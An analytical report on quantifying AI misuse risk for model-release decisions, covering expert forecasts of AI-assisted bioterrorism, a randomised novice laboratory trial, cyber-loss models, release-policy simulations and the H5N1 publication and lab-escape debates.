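Some other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the generalists' answers were close to the experts'. The safeguards in the last row are closed weights, protection against attempts to trick a model into answering harmful requests, and a legal requirement that synthetic DNA makers screen customers and orders. Together they remove about nine tenths of the increase. A developer who publishes weights gives up part of this protection, so the 0.4% estimate does not apply to open-weight releases.

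The Institute's figures are group medians, each with a confidence interval. The interval shows how precisely the survey estimated the median, and it can be narrow even when the experts disagree widely. It therefore cannot be used as a second-order distribution.

### What happened when a condition came true

Most participants thought that LLMs would not match the top virologists until after 2030. The Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. The Institute thinks LLMs have probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

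Taken literally, the survey implies that the median expert should now put the risk at about 1.5%. But Parry and colleagues' first survey, run some months after the o3 result, again found a median of 0.3%. Their question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two surveys had different samples, and some forecasters may not have heard about o3. Still, the most likely explanation is that forecasters find a test score more alarming as a hypothesis than after a model has achieved it and no disaster has followed. A developer should not enter 1.5% in a risk model just because the condition has come true.

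### The Active Site trial

The condition about non-experts is closer to a real threat than a test score is, but it is much harder to check. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of something similar, run by the nonprofit Active Site. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading LLMs without the usual safety filters. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the tasks.

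The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with LLMs got at least slightly further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. An analysis designed after the trial pooled all five tasks and estimated that LLMs multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore does not rule out that LLMs more than doubled novices' chances of success.

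Parry and colleagues had collected forecasts before anyone saw the results.

| Median forecast of the share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, followed by the 30 biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Of the 15 most accurate forecasters on 12 questions, ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that a developer should prefer superforecasters to virologists.

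The evidence against the median forecast is much stronger. If LLM users' chance of success had been 27%, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million.

### How much the forecasters learned

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Twenty-six of them lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

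The success rate with LLMs was about a fifth of what the median forecaster had expected, but the median risk estimate fell by only a third. The smaller drop is reasonable because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill, and because the definition of "human-caused" also covered accidental releases, which have little to do with novices using chatbots.

Forecasters also estimated what the outbreak risk would be if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of people with LLMs succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. A tenfold increase in the success rate therefore raised the median estimate about fourfold.

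These answers suggest that such a trial could change a release decision. Suppose a board would withhold a model if it thought the outbreak risk was above 0.5%. It would then release the model after a result near 5% and withhold it after a result near 25%. But the median forecaster expected a success rate of only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so a board that trusted those forecasts would expect to learn little that would affect its decision. It would also have to consider how wrong the same forecasters had been about the first trial.

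Parry and colleagues also report less disagreement in the second survey, with substantially smaller gaps between the upper and lower quartiles. They cannot separate the effect of the trial from the effect of seeing other people's forecasts. People who copy one another also converge, which makes the second-order distribution look narrower without adding any information about the risk.

The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author's reflections published by METR (2026). Developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The METR post proposes running a trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between, but only where a developer can still tighten safeguards after release. Developers can't do that once they publish a model's weights, so they need the evidence before release.

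The post also warns that a trial may underestimate what a model can do for a determined user. For example, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped them find their mistakes. The result is for models from mid-2025, so it is a baseline for later trials but poor evidence that a more capable model is safe.

### The mean behind the median

An expected-utility maximiser who gives each forecaster equal weight needs the mean of their estimates. The quartiles from the first survey set a lower limit on it. A quarter of forecasters gave at least 1%, another quarter at least 0.3% and another at least 0.005%, so the mean was at least

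0.25 × 1% + 0.25 × 0.3% + 0.25 × 0.005% ≈ 0.33%.

The true figure is probably much higher, because some people in the top quarter must have given estimates above 1%. If the upper half of the estimates followed a lognormal curve through the median and the upper quartile, the mean would be about 1.4%, nearly five times the median. With a similar curve for the lower half, geometric pooling would give only about 0.05%. The choice of pooling rule would then affect the risk estimate far more than the trial did.

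The same problem affects models that combine several uncertain quantities. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. The model multiplies six parameters, from the number of people with relevant training to the number of deaths if an epidemic takes off. Righetti compares the present risk with a future in which AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates synthesise a virus and also helps with planning.

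The last column below, which is not from Righetti, gives the mean of a lognormal distribution. The distribution's median is the central estimate, and its 90% interval has the same ratio of upper to lower end as the reported interval.

| | Central estimate | 90% interval | Approximate mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual probability, baseline | 0.15% | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.35% |
| Annual probability, with AI help | 1.05% | 0.15% to 12.75% | 2.6% |
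| Annual deaths, baseline | 2,000 | 146 to 35,000 | 8,000 |
| Annual deaths, with AI help | 14,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 | 58,000 |

Righetti describes the central figures for deaths as expected deaths, but they are medians of the simulated results. Based on these medians, AI help adds 12,000 deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion. Based on the approximate means, it adds about 50,000. A government that compared the cost of a safeguard with the median would therefore underestimate the safeguard's benefit by a factor of about four.

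Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median probabilities were close to Righetti's, at 0.1% for the baseline and 0.6% with AI help, but some pairs of reviewers gave non-overlapping 90% intervals for the same parameter. The median reviewer's uncertainty also grew at each stage, from about a factor of 10 for the number of capable people to 100 for the probability of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

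The estimated harm depends heavily on the deadliest epidemics. Most of Righetti's historical sources imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Righetti uses 2.5 million, with a 90% interval whose upper bound is 10 million. In a scenario where AI also helps to discover new viruses, the upper bound rises to 100 million. The annual probability in that scenario rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but the central estimate of deaths rises from 14,000 to 52,000.

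### From benchmark scores to cyber losses

Developers usually know how a model scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, but not how much harm a given score implies. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes a pilot study in which researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, tried to connect the two. They showed security specialists tasks of increasing difficulty from a hacking benchmark. For each task, the specialists estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an LLM that could solve it. Starting from a baseline of 25% without AI, they gave 30–35% for the LLMs of the time and 40–65% for one that could solve the hardest tasks. The specialists disagreed widely, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misread the question.

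Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine kinds of attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites this study as the work of Barrett and colleagues and counts it among the few foundations of the field. For each kind of attack, the expected annual loss is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

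The researchers take each factor's value without AI from threat intelligence data and past cases, and one expert reviews each model. Experts then see these baseline values and give a best guess and a plausible range for each factor, assuming attackers have AI that can solve a given benchmark task. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. This produces a distribution of expected losses that weights each expert equally, as in linear pooling.

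Taking all the factors from one expert at a time preserves any correlation between them. If the experts who expect more attempts also expect a larger share to succeed, averaging each factor across experts before combining the factors would understate the losses, as it did for the weak and strong models.

Upper limits on the distributions restrict the tail. For quantities such as damage, the model uses a curve with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, whose mean is

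(a + 4m + b)/6.

If an attack would most likely cost $2 million, and at least $1 million, the mean cost is about $18 million with an upper limit of $100 million and $168 million with a limit of $1 billion. In both cases, the mean depends almost entirely on the upper limit and very little on the best guess. The model derives that limit from the expert's range and excludes losses above it.

The researchers acknowledge this weakness. They think damage per attack probably has a fat tail, which experts find hard to judge by intuition, and they recommend modelling it separately. They also suggest giving decision-makers the probability that losses will exceed a certain amount. They advise against using their present figures for decisions.

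Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one kind of attack, ransomware against smaller companies. In their results, more than three quarters of the loss distribution lay below the mean. An LLM playing five different experts supplied the estimates for the other eight kinds of attack. On the ransomware case, the LLM's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower and its distributions had thinner tails.

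In the model, these thin tails produced the strange result that current AI reduces expected losses from two kinds of attack. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they had also replaced wide, skewed baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. A developer who compares a carefully researched baseline with a hasty estimate of the risk after release could make the same mistake and conclude that the release is safer than it is.

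### Other estimates

Surveys with broader questions give much higher figures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual. By comparison, an annual risk of 0.3% comes to 1.5% over five years. Much of the difference may come from the survey's definition of catastrophe, which included financial losses above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. Many of the 24 risks also do not involve misuse.

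In late 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page gave a crowd forecast of 7% for a high-consequence event caused by bioengineering before 2030, or a little under 2% a year. The question covers diseases of animals and plants as well as people. In May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. Neither forecast can replace the misuse probability for a particular model, because each is for a different event.

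In an earlier tournament, the gap between superforecasters and biorisk experts depended heavily on the question. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, describes forecasts that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made in 2022. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from pathogens by 2100 at 0.012%, while the median biorisk expert put it at 1.01%, about 84 times as high. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers about specific dangers such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. Williams cautions that the biorisk experts are unlikely to represent their field, because only seven completed the final survey and the organisers had recruited partly among people already worried about existential risk.

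### How far to trust the forecasts

Nobody has yet deliberately caused an epidemic on the scale these models consider, and a few years without one will not show which forecast was right. The chance of a decade without a large human-caused epidemic is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Such a decade would therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.13.

Forecasters can be tested sooner on intermediate questions, and so far they have erred in both directions. They expected LLMs to match virologists on a written test years later than LLMs did, and then overestimated how much LLMs would help novices in a laboratory. A developer therefore cannot correct expert forecasts by moving them all up or down. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether current evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities overstate or understate the risk. It would help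 to have more predictions that can be checked, such as the nine in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, about how an AI-enabled terrorist attack may occur.

Adding experts to a survey improves its average less than it seems to, because experts read the same research and can make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 46 experts' estimates is about as reliable as the average of two independent estimates. If the correlation is 0.2, it is as reliable as the average of fewer than five. Righetti's reviewers had also read a draft of the report before they gave their figures, which may partly explain why their medians were so close to Righetti's.

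Conditional forecasts can also overstate the risk added by releasing one model. A forecaster who assumes that LLMs match top virologists by early 2026 may infer that AI is advancing quickly everywhere, and that several other developers will have dangerous models by 2028. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would then include risks that withholding one model could not prevent. To estimate marginal risk, a developer should ask forecasters for one probability if it publishes the model and another if it does not, with the rest of the industry starting from the same position in both cases. It should also ask each forecaster for a mean as well as a best guess.

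## Calibrated models of AI release

A release decision has to combine a forecast of misuse with the benefits of release, the alternatives and the likely behaviour of attackers. Two models do this with many uncertain inputs. Commey (2026) compares four release policies for a dual-use AI model. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, calculate how long a laboratory should let defenders use a new AI model before releasing it to everyone else. Both report how often each policy performs best across many combinations of inputs, which is not the same as its expected value.

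### Four policies and three groups

Commey's four release policies are controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The three groups that matter are sophisticated attackers, opportunists and defenders.

As in Commey's formula for marginal risk, defenders and sophisticated attackers who lack the model find substitutes at constant yearly rates. The rates for separate routes add up. For example, if stealing the weights would take four years on average and imitating the model would take two, the rates are 0.25 and 0.5, and the combined rate of 0.75 means an average wait of 16 months. The baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

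Commey discounts the future at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year. A group with rate λ then has a substitute during a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted future. Controlled access therefore deprives sophisticated attackers of 27% of their discounted time with the capability, and defenders of 33%. This is the main argument against withholding, although it does not apply to opportunists.

Harm depends on the capability gap Δ, which is the attackers' capability minus the defenders'. The baseline harm per year is

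h(Δ) = 0.625 × ln(1 + e^(1.6Δ)).

This function is convex, so a large gap causes disproportionate harm. Under controlled access, harm is 0.46 a year when neither side has a substitute. It rises to 1.24 if only the attackers find one and falls to 0.12 if only the defenders do. If those last two cases are equally likely, the average harm is 0.68, but harm at the average gap is only 0.47. Commey correctly averages the harm, not the gap, over the random times at which each side finds a substitute.

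The irreversibility cost is counted once and covers lasting losses that the yearly figures leave out, such as those that occur because nobody can recall the weights. It is 0.38 for safeguarded weights, 0.52 for minimally restricted weights and 0 for controlled access.

For safeguarded weights, the baseline benefit is 0.34 a year. The contest between sophisticated attackers and defenders causes 0.36 of harm, and opportunists cause another 0.24. The yearly total is about −0.256, or −0.73 when discounted over the whole future. Subtracting the irreversibility cost gives −1.11. For any one set of inputs, the model ranks policies by expected welfare.

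### Counting the winners

To see how the ranking depends on the inputs, Commey chose ranges for thirteen of them and selected 2,048 complete sets of inputs, spread evenly over all the combinations.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of points won | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defenders first, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
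| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The policy that wins most often is not the best one at the baseline, where a defender-first period of 1.72 years is slightly ahead.

The shares depend heavily on the ranges. With narrower ranges, controlled access is the best option at only 7.7% of points. Within the original ranges, it is best at 2.5% of points in the lowest quarter for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. Commey warns that the shares "carry no probability or confidence interpretation". A developer who read 43.6% as the chance that safeguarded release is right would be assuming that every point is equally likely, but the ranges were chosen to illustrate competing mechanisms and do not come from data.

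Choosing the option that wins most often would resemble the domain criterion, which the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) explain in *Tough enough?* that this criterion gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities and selects the act that is best on the largest share of them. Those equal weights are a second-order distribution, so anyone who accepts them as credences also has a mean probability, and could use it to calculate expected utility instead of counting wins.

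Mogensen and Thorstad consider the reply that the weights might measure how robust a choice is, without being probabilities. This is more plausible if no single probability assignment is correct. But the time an attacker would need to find a substitute is a fact about the world, even if nobody knows it, so weights on its possible values look very much like ordinary credences.

The count also favours the defender-first policy because Commey chooses the best length for it separately at each point. A real developer has to choose a length without knowing which point is correct. Narrow wins also count as much as large ones. Of this policy's 642 wins, 118 are by less than 0.01, while the median winning margin across all the points is 0.227.

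### A race to patch or exploit

Landolt and colleagues model a contest over software flaws. A laboratory first commits to a policy, and a defender and an attacker then respond. The laboratory can release the new model to both at once, give it to the defender up to 48 weeks early, or withhold it from both. Anyone without the new model uses the previous one.

The defender and the attacker can each attempt one step per week. The defender must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. The patch then takes nine weeks to reach every system. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then do damage every week until the patch has spread. Once the patch ships, the attacker can also find the flaw by working backwards from the patch.

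The capability rates are the chances that an attempt succeeds in a given week. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, they are 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing a patch. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, they are 22%, 14%, 24% and 29%. A step with a 25% weekly chance of success takes four weeks on average. The rates therefore give the average time each side needs if it works on one flaw without interruption and the attacker does not use the patch.

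| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Neither | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |

The defender is ahead on average only when it alone has the new model, so better models do not help it much if both sides get them. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare barely changes. When there are two flaws to fix, the laboratory's best policy for Mythos Preview is to give the defender 24 weeks of early access, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

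### Where the rates come from

Nobody has measured these weekly rates. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play a panel of five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results. For each change from one model to the next, they then drew 150 sets of rates from bell curves with the average and spread of the panel's answers for each rate. They found the best policy for each draw, assuming one flaw and a delay cost of 0.05 a week.

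| New model (previous model) | Draws in which early access was best | Median length of early access | Middle 80% of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 weeks | 8–36 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 weeks | 9–25 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 weeks | 2–15 weeks |
| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 weeks | 9–15 weeks |

The spread of the panel's answers probably understates the uncertainty. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested this elicitation method on hacking benchmarks with known results. The averages were good, with typical errors of about five percentage points for the two leading models. But the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

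Using one language model for the whole panel makes this worse. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of ransomware, different personas on the same model ended up only 0.5 percentage points apart after seeing a summary of each other's views, while the same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points. The figures of 80% to 95% therefore mostly reflect variation among GPT-5.1's own answers.

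### Why a share of draws is not expected utility

Suppose the developer in the running example has 15% credence in the high misuse probability instead of 10%. If it draws many values of p from its distribution, release is the better choice in 85% of them, a share as high as some in the table above. But the expected value of release is

0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × (−7) = −0.285.

The developer should withhold the model. The share of draws in which release is better than withholding counts a gain of 0.9 and a loss of 7 equally, while expected utility weighs each by its size. Release is worthwhile here only if it is better in more than 88.6% of draws. If the possible loss were 70, the threshold would be 98.7%.

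Health economists have the same problem when they compare treatments. In *Beyond the cost‐effectiveness acceptability curve* (2019), David Epstein simulated seven treatments for varicose veins, valuing a year of healthy life at £20,000. One treatment was best in 33% of simulations but ranked only fourth by average net benefit, because it came fifth or worse in more than a quarter of them. Another was best in only 4% of simulations but had the second-highest average.

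A further problem with the shares in Landolt and colleagues' table is that the laboratory chooses as though it knew the true rates. "Early access" covers 48 possible lengths, and the laboratory picks the best one after each draw. In the running example, a developer who could choose after seeing the true value of p would have an expected payoff of 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 instead of −0.285. A laboratory that has to commit before learning the true rates needs the average payoff of a fixed length across all the draws.

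In this game, though, the average would probably support early access too. An attacker with the better model could always choose to use it less, so withholding it cannot make the contest worse for the defender. Compared with immediate public release, a fixed 12-week early-access period can therefore lose only about 0.6 in delay costs, apart from any change in the defender's running costs. For Mythos Preview, the defender's welfare rose by 2.17 on average when the laboratory chose the best policy for each draw. A fixed period would gain somewhat less, but the gain would have to shrink a lot to fall below 0.6.

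This argument depends on the possible downsides of early access. In the game, the selected defenders never leak the model and no other defenders go without it. Commey also leaves out leaks, but assumes that the selected group has less than half the reach of all defenders combined.

### Attackers respond to the policy

In Landolt and colleagues' game, the attacker acts after the laboratory has chosen its policy, so the frequency of attacks depends on that policy. A developer who applied the frequency under public release, 0.34, to early access would overstate attacks by about a quarter. The defender's actions also matter, because shipping a patch protects the systems that install it but helps attackers find the vulnerability in systems that have not.

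The misuse probability p therefore depends on the release policy. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how treating attackers like earthquakes can lead to a bad decision. In its example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill 1 million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000.

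An attacker who knows only these odds will choose B, so protecting against B alone looks best. If the attacker can first find out whether B would work, there is a 60% chance that they use B successfully and a 40% chance that they switch to A. In that case, protecting against B alone saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both saves 576,000.

If the defender does not know whether the attacker can do this research, Brown and Cox recommend a maxmin rule, which here means protecting against both. The defender could also maximize expected utility. Protecting against B saves 540,000 lives on average whether or not the attacker can do the research. Protecting against both saves 480,000 if the attacker cannot, so it is better only if the defender thinks the probability that the attacker can is above 62.5%.

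The same reasoning applies to a model that helps attackers test their plans. Its effect on p depends on what they could learn with it and which targets they would then choose. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* likewise concludes that probabilistic event trees alone are not enough to model terrorism.

A published risk assessment can also affect p. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of likely attacks and avoids the ones at the top, which makes the ranking wrong. A developer's estimate of p for each policy should therefore allow for how attackers would react to the policy and to anything the developer publishes about the risk.

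Commey's model allows for less of this. Attackers put more effort into finding a substitute that is worth more to them, but their rate does not depend on how strictly the developer controls access. In practice, tighter control might give them more reason to steal the weights.

### Tails, linked inputs and later changes

Neither model includes a fat tail. In Landolt and colleagues' game, the attacker can do at most one unit of damage a week, so the total cannot exceed 48. In Commey's model, a rare catastrophe can enter only through the irreversibility cost, which is at most 0.90 for safeguarded weights even in the widest ranges. At that model's baseline, safeguarded release is better than controlled access by 0.347. An additional 0.35% chance of a loss of 100 would reverse that ranking.

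Both models also draw their uncertain inputs independently. In Commey's design, an AI model that is especially useful to sophisticated attackers is no more likely than any other to be useful to opportunists, although the same abilities could help both. In Landolt and colleagues' model, the panel put the weekly chance of testing a patch successfully at 28% for Opus 4.5 and 29% for Opus 4.6, with a standard deviation of six percentage points for each. With independent draws, the newer model is worse at this step about 45% of the time. A panel that overestimates one model would probably overestimate the next one too, so the true chance that the newer model is worse is likely to be much lower. Independent draws may partly explain why early access won least often for Opus 4.6.

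Neither model includes ambiguity aversion. To apply the smooth model, a board would need each policy's welfare at every point and a credence in each point. To apply maxmin, it would need only each policy's worst result, but that result would depend even more on the ranges than the shares do.

Finally, in both models the laboratory commits to a policy at the start and cannot revise it, unlike the planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, who learns over time. This matters most for early access. At Commey's baseline, the selected defenders have a 72% chance of having their protection running before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release. There is a 27% chance that the attackers find a substitute first, which removes much of the reason for waiting. The defenders need less than five months on average to get their protection running, but the laboratory waits almost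 21 months whatever happens, partly because waiting also postpones opportunistic misuse and the irreversibility cost.

A laboratory that monitored events might release the AI model sooner if attackers already had an equivalent, or later if defenders were behind. Commey recommends tying the release to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems, and stating in advance what would reopen the decision. The decision model does not include the value of this flexibility, so it may undervalue early access and controlled access compared with publishing the weights immediately.

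## Records of actual release decisions

People who decide whether to release dangerous research or powerful AI models rarely publish a probability of misuse. More often they state a rule, such as withholding anything a reader could directly misuse, and argue about whether it applies to the case. The best-documented example is the dispute that began in 2011 over whether to publish bird flu research.

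### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread between people. In 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered it so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as a model for human influenza. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power over publication.

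In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board was mainly concerned about deliberate misuse, and less about accidents in laboratories that copied the work. Berns and Casadevall (2012), in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern*, wrote on the board's behalf that the possible harm was unusually large and exceeded the benefits of publication. The board seems to have compared expected harm with benefit, but it did not publish a figure for either.

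Four months later, after the scientists had revised their papers and presented new data, the board changed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some corrections. Under the rule in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board supported open publication unless readers could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or unless the risks were "so significant that no amount of potential benefits can justify the risks".

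The members disagreed about whether Fouchier's paper met that test. The majority thought the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. The minority thought they did and that the paper would enable misuse in the near term. The minority also doubted that health officials could soon use the mutations to spot dangerous viruses in nature, because natural strains might evolve differently.

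The board said that the new information had changed its "risk/benefit calculation", MDedge reported. In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns also cited the lack of a good international system for sending the missing details to the people who needed them, and of any agency willing to run one.

Losing that option could have reversed the recommendation even if the misuse probability had not changed. Suppose full publication has a benefit of 1 and a possible harm of 1,000, and a redacted paper keeps 80% of the benefit and 10% of the risk. Redaction is then better than full publication if the misuse probability is above about 0.022%. Without redaction, the board should recommend full publication if the probability is below 0.1%. If the mean probability is between those figures, the best choice changes from redaction to full publication when redaction becomes impractical.

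The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on April 20, 2012, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

The mean risk estimate might have led to a different decision, because a majority vote follows the median member, whose estimate can differ from the mean. None of the eighteen members published their own estimates, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the twelve members in the majority thought publication would add a 1 in 100,000 chance of a deliberate pandemic, while the other six thought it would add 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1 in 2,900. If such a pandemic would kill 10 million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths by the majority's estimate and 3,400 by the mean. If the paper would save 1,000 lives through better surveillance,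 the majority would vote to publish it, even though the expected deaths by the mean estimate exceed the lives saved.

Nobody is known to have used the papers to cause an outbreak, but fourteen years without one is little evidence of who was right, as with the forecasts of epidemics.

### The risk of a laboratory escape

People then began to debate the risk of accidents. In 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories, the United States paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous in mammals. This was a different decision from whether to publish, because redacting a paper may stop a reader from misusing it but does not prevent a leak from the laboratory where the work was done.

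*Gain-of-Function Research* also points out that accidents leave a historical record, while misuse depends on the unpredictable choices of hostile people. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy the US government hired to assess the risks, put the annual chance of an accidental pandemic from such research in the United States at between 0.002% and 0.1%. It judged the risk from deliberate misuse to be about as serious, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Only the accident figure rests on such a record, so the estimates below should not be used as misuse probabilities.

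Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied two factors to estimate the chance of a pandemic:

infections per laboratory-year × chance that an infection spreads globally.

The infection rate came from US reports from 2004 to 2010 on laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Workers at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, caught four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. Models of influenza gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infection would spread widely. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

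Lipsitch and Inglesby then estimated that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. Multiplying these figures gives about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths, although the article printed a lower range. They put the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier started from the same reports and reached an estimate about 40 million times lower. The table shows how much each of his changes reduced the estimate, with all figures converted to one laboratory with ten workers.

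| Change | Estimate divided by |
|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses: fewer than one, instead of four | 4 |
| Assume ten workers instead of the average of 34 | 3.4 |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Infected workers shed less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 |

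The first five changes reduce the yearly chance of an infection from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 1 million. The last three make an infection 20,000 times less likely to spread. Fouchier concluded that an infection followed by any transmission would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. Seeing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years does not show that the rate is very low, because by a standard statistical rule the true rate could be as high as 3/2,044, or 0.15%, close to the 0.2% they had started with. The original rate also already reflected vaccines and drugs for many of the pathogens, so Fouchier counted some of that protection twice. They estimated that vaccination and treatment would make an infected worker five to eight times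 less infectious at best, not 100 times. They called the factor of 10 for extra safety measures arbitrary and saw no data behind the factor of 100 for quarantine.

Their most important objection was that several of Fouchier's protections depend on someone noticing the exposure. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had sent out dangerous material that they believed was harmless. Sealed cabinets and quarantine at the original laboratory would not protect people elsewhere who received it.

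A small chance that an infection goes unnoticed can account for most of the average risk. Suppose 5% of infections go unnoticed, and that in those cases neither quarantine nor reduced shedding helps. Even if the ferret-adapted virus is half as likely to spread in people, the overall chance that an infection spreads is then at least 0.05 × 0.5 × 5%, or 0.125%, which is 500 times Fouchier's lowest figure. Fouchier's calculation multiplies the protections as though they all worked in every case, but it should average over the cases where they work and those where they fail together.

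The record is also not enough to determine how likely an infection is to spread. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, US laboratories reported eleven infections of all kinds from 2004 to 2010, and none spread to anyone else. That result is compatible with a true chance of spread of up to about 24% per infection. In addition, none of the eleven infections involved a virus.

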